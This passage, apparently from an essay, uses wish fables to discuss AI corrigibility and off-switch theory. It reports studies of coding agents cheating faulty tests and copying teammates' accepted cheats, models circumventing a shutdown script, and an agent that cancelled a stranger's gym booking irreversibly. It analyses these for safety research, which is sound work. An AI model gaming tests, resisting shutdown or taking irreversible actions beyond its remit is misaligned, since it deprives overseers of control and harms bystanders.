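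More recent evidence shows that AI agents sometimes disregard a wish even when it is stated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that wrote code. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or write code specifically to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents worked in teams and their shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too.

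Adding one sentence to the instructions could have a large effect. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, even though the rule against cheating still applied. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

In their written reasoning, agents often cited the earlier acceptance. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". If that was their real reason, they treated the rule as one piece of evidence about what people wanted and let the record outweigh it. This is a problem for Russell's proposal, because a machine that never takes a request as final may treat prohibitions the same way. Vaid warns, however, that written reasoning can leave out the true causes of a model's behaviour, and permission cannot be the whole explanation. Even when an AI reviewer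 had rejected nearly every cheat in the record, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one, perhaps because it showed them a method that worked.

The results also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time. In all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test, much as Russell's robot would have checked with Midas about his food. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain the variation, but tested only one Anthropic model. Vaid also notes that another team had found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than the competing OpenAI model.

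## The last wish as a means of correction

Blaise can restore Fanchon's nose because several circumstances happen to favour him. He sees at once what his curse has done, he can still speak, and he has a wish left. Jupiter grants that wish, and the pudding comes off without lasting damage. If any of these circumstances had been different, the pudding would probably have stayed on her nose.

### What the couple need in order to recover

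A black pudding on somebody's nose is easy to notice, but the farmer in Perrault's preface does not find out that he needed wind until he harvests straw without grain, when the season is over. People who supervise AI systems can also have trouble noticing mistakes in time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on systems that learn from human ratings. When the raters see only part of what such a system does, it can learn to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

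The pudding also hangs over Fanchon's mouth, but this matters little because the wishes belong to her husband. In the Hungarian tale the wife makes the wishes, so a sausage in the same place could have stopped her from wishing it away. The weaver with two heads dies before he can ask for anything else. Similarly, someone in charge of an AI system has to be present and able to reach the controls before the damage is done.

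If Blaise had made himself king before he lost his temper, he would have had no wish left to restore his wife's nose. AI users seem better off, since they can usually type another instruction, but an agent may take hundreds of steps between instructions.

Jupiter can easily obey the last wish because he is finished with each wish once he has granted it, and removing the pudding doesn't interfere with anything he is trying to do. A machine that optimizes a fixed objective is still pursuing it when someone tries to correct the machine. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the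 researchers told the models to comply, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2% of cases, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%.

These models are now more than a year old, and some of the resistance may have come from confusion. Thorstad reports that a Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that they could carry out the shutdown by asking for the next problem. He also points out that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept working, so the experiment is little evidence of what they would do in a disaster.

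The parents in "The Monkey's Paw" know what has gone wrong, can still speak, and have wishes left that the paw will obey, but they can't get their son back as he was. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives examples of irreversible changes that an AI agent might make, such as using up a nonrenewable resource or permanently changing what people want. A change in what people want would be hard even to recognize as damage. If the curse had made Fanchon fond of the pudding, the couple might never have thought of removing it.

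A wish meant to undo an earlier one can also go wrong, as when the husband in the *1001 Nights* asks to be rid of too much.

### What a reserve wish is worth

To illustrate how much the chance to undo a wish can be worth, suppose each wish for something good brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.7 and a harm of 50 with probability 0.3. The average value of a wish is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so someone who makes three such wishes can expect to lose 24.

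A more careful woman makes one wish and looks at the result. If it is harmful, she undoes it with the second wish and stops, no better or worse off than before. If it is good, she wishes for another gain and keeps the third wish in case she has to undo the second. Because she can cancel any harm, her first wish is worth 7 on average. She makes a second wish for gain 70% of the time, which adds 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 and brings the plan's average value to 11.9. She never uses the third wish for gain, because she would have no wish left to undo it. She needs it to undo harm only 21% of the time, when the first wish goes well and the second doesn't.

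The probability that she meets a harm is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. If any harm has a probability q of being irreversible, irreversible harms lower the plan's expected value by 0.51 × 50 × q, to 11.9 − 25.5q. This reaches zero near q = 0.47. Above that, she should refuse the wishes, as Blaise tried to do when he first saw the thunderbolt.

The calculation assumes that the wishes are independent, that undoing has no side effects, and that she stops after any harm. Independence is doubtful, because a granter that misunderstood one wish may well misunderstand the request to undo it. The example also makes every harm the same size. If irreversible harms counted as 500 instead of 50, the plan would stop being worthwhile when q is only about 0.05.

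### A regret button that nobody can press

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the mechanism for correcting a wish stops the user from correcting it. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also make some outcomes more likely by giving them a lower chance of a reset. The pump has no mind and doesn't understand English.

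The pump's user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with his elderly mother trapped inside. He holds up her photograph so that the pump can identify her, then sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly taking it away from the centre.

The pump has an Emergency Regret Button for such occasions. Every request automatically includes a huge penalty for futures in which the user presses it, so the pump should avoid anything that would upset him that much. He can't remember ever having pressed it, and he might have taken that as a good sign, but the penalty also doesn't apply to futures in which he can't press it. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him.

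Jupiter loses nothing when Blaise asks him to undo a wish, whereas the pump avoids outcomes in which its user asks for a correction. The button's objective is also misspecified, because it penalizes pressing the button rather than the user's regret. Pressing it would also have been too late to help the mother.

The user could forbid explosions, but then his mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A safe genie would have to share all the values people use to judge outcomes, and then nobody would need to word a wish.

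Yudkowsky divides genies into those that can safely be told to do what the wisher should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. Jupiter is hard to classify because he is extremely powerful and plainly doesn't act on Blaise's concern for his wife, yet the couple come to no lasting harm. They escape it partly because he doesn't look for unexpected ways to satisfy a wish. Yudkowsky's warning applies better to a granter that chooses its own means, as AI agents do.

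In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. He says this is false, and that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI. The essay is about how complicated human values are. That complexity matters for giving a machine the right goals, which is a separate problem from getting it to predict what people want.

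### Why a machine might let itself be stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Russell, a co-author, has explained why an ordinary machine might not leave it alone by saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with a fixed objective usually achieves less of it after somebody turns it off.

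Their game has one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure whether she would like the result. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or turn the robot off.

With the numbers from the wish example, acting at once is worth −8 on average. If the robot waits and the person judges correctly, it gains 10 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, so waiting is worth 7 on average. The action doesn't have to be reversible, because she stops it before it does harm. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is provably never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. But waiting helps only if her decision depends on how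 good the action is. The robot would learn nothing by waiting to see whether lightning hit the switch at random.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Neth recounts an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* in which Rob, an AI assistant, decides whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. If Rob asks, Alice refuses in the 40% of cases where she would dislike the hotel, and the average value rises from 10 to 18. If the range is −10 to 90, asking raises the average only from 40 to 40.5.

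Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she deceives herself about what she wants. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the confident Rob does better by booking without asking. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table.

| What Rob believes the hotel is worth | Book at once | Ask, if Alice never errs | Error rate above which asking is worse |
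|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | About 31% |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 | About 1.2% |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

A robot that is certain about what a person wants gains nothing by asking, and it has a reason not to ask if the person might make a mistake. Not asking is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

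Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, the confident Rob does not object to hearing her answer but will book the hotel whatever she says.

### When the machine is wrong about what people want

People most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, but the mistake may be in the part that makes the machine stop when told to. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine with a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function. When the error matters, the faulty machine ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. This happens in only 5% of cases, but the machine still does more harm than good on average, because it can gain at most 2. Wiring it to obey the shutdown order solves the problem until the machine finds a way to avoid situations in which the person can give that order.

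MIRI has made a related objection, which *Problem of fully updated deference* describes. A machine that defers because it is unsure of people's values has a reason to learn them by watching people, but once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. It may also resist being turned off earlier, so that it can act on what it expects to learn. If it learns the right values, this might be fine. If its starting assumptions lead it to the wrong ones, people will need the off switch just when the machine no longer has a reason to let them use it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

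*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds a milder form of the same problem. A robot is less obedient than it should be when its model of a person's preferences leaves out something she cares about, and more obedient when the model includes irrelevant features. The kind of omission that spoils a stated objective can therefore also make the robot less likely to accept correction.

A machine may have good reason to act without asking even when it shares the person's goal and she never errs. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old one or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

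| Her system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the best she can do is approve when she has the new system and refuse when she has the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. If the assistant told her everything it knows, it could leave every decision to her. Partial communication is less reliable, and Garber and colleagues show that it sometimes makes the best assistant defer less.

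All this assumes a machine that is already trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a machine a difficult open problem, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts being shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of built-in values is enough to guarantee that a machine accepts shutdown in a one-round version of Garber's game. One of these values is keeping the off switch working, nearly the opposite of the Outcome Pump's penalty for pressing the button.

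Thorstad thinks the danger may be smaller than much of this work implies. A request to stop is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen, so a machine that cares at all about people would usually have a strong reason to comply. He compares it to his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found in the street but usually drops it when told. Even when the dog disobeys, he writes, "he will not eat me". This is a fair reply to anyone who treats resistance as inevitable. It applies less well to Carey's machine, which mistakes the disaster for a benefit. Thorstad also limits his argument to catastrophes that threaten humanity's future, and most failures of correction will be much smaller than that.

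### Inspecting the wish before it is granted

A small failure of this kind made the news in Australia in August 2026. A man known as Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use websites and other software, to book his gym classes. The agent found that the booking system didn't enforce its own limits and booked him in months ahead. When he was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, it tried cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, which worked and moved Andrew up to third.

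Andrew asked the agent to reverse it, and it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back". The agent had told him what had happened, he could give it another instruction, and it apparently had no objection to following one. The only obstacle to correcting the result was that the action could not be reversed. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, called the behaviour specification gaming and recommended that a person review and approve what such agents do (ASD, 2026).

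Some readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories would usually refuse to do this sort of thing. Schneier writes in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) that he had been using this kind of example as a hypothetical in his talks about AI genies.

Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, discussed the gym case in an August 2026 article. He writes that the old stories gave people one chance to get a wish right, and that we can do better with AI. A human or another AI could ask an AI agent how it intends to fulfil a request and inspect the plan before it acts. It is hard to foresee every strange thing an agent might do, but much easier to see what is wrong with a plan that includes cancelling somebody else's booking.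 Because the inspector can also be wrong, Zhu wants to combine inspection with software rules, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps.

In the wish example, a woman who could recognize and refuse every harmful plan would gain 21 on average from three wishes, even if each refusal used up a wish. That is more than the 11.9 she gets by undoing harms afterwards, and it doesn't depend on whether the harms are reversible. If she missed one harmful plan in ten and could undo nothing, she would still average 16.5. But she would have to read the plans, and most people would soon be tempted to stop reading if an agent asked for approval at every step.

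Zhu's remark about having one chance fits Midas better than it fits Blaise and Fanchon, who had three chances and still gained almost nothing. After the pudding arrived, they had two wishes left and knew that Jupiter was counting whatever Blaise said aloud. Their plan to wait until morning would still have worked, but they argued instead.
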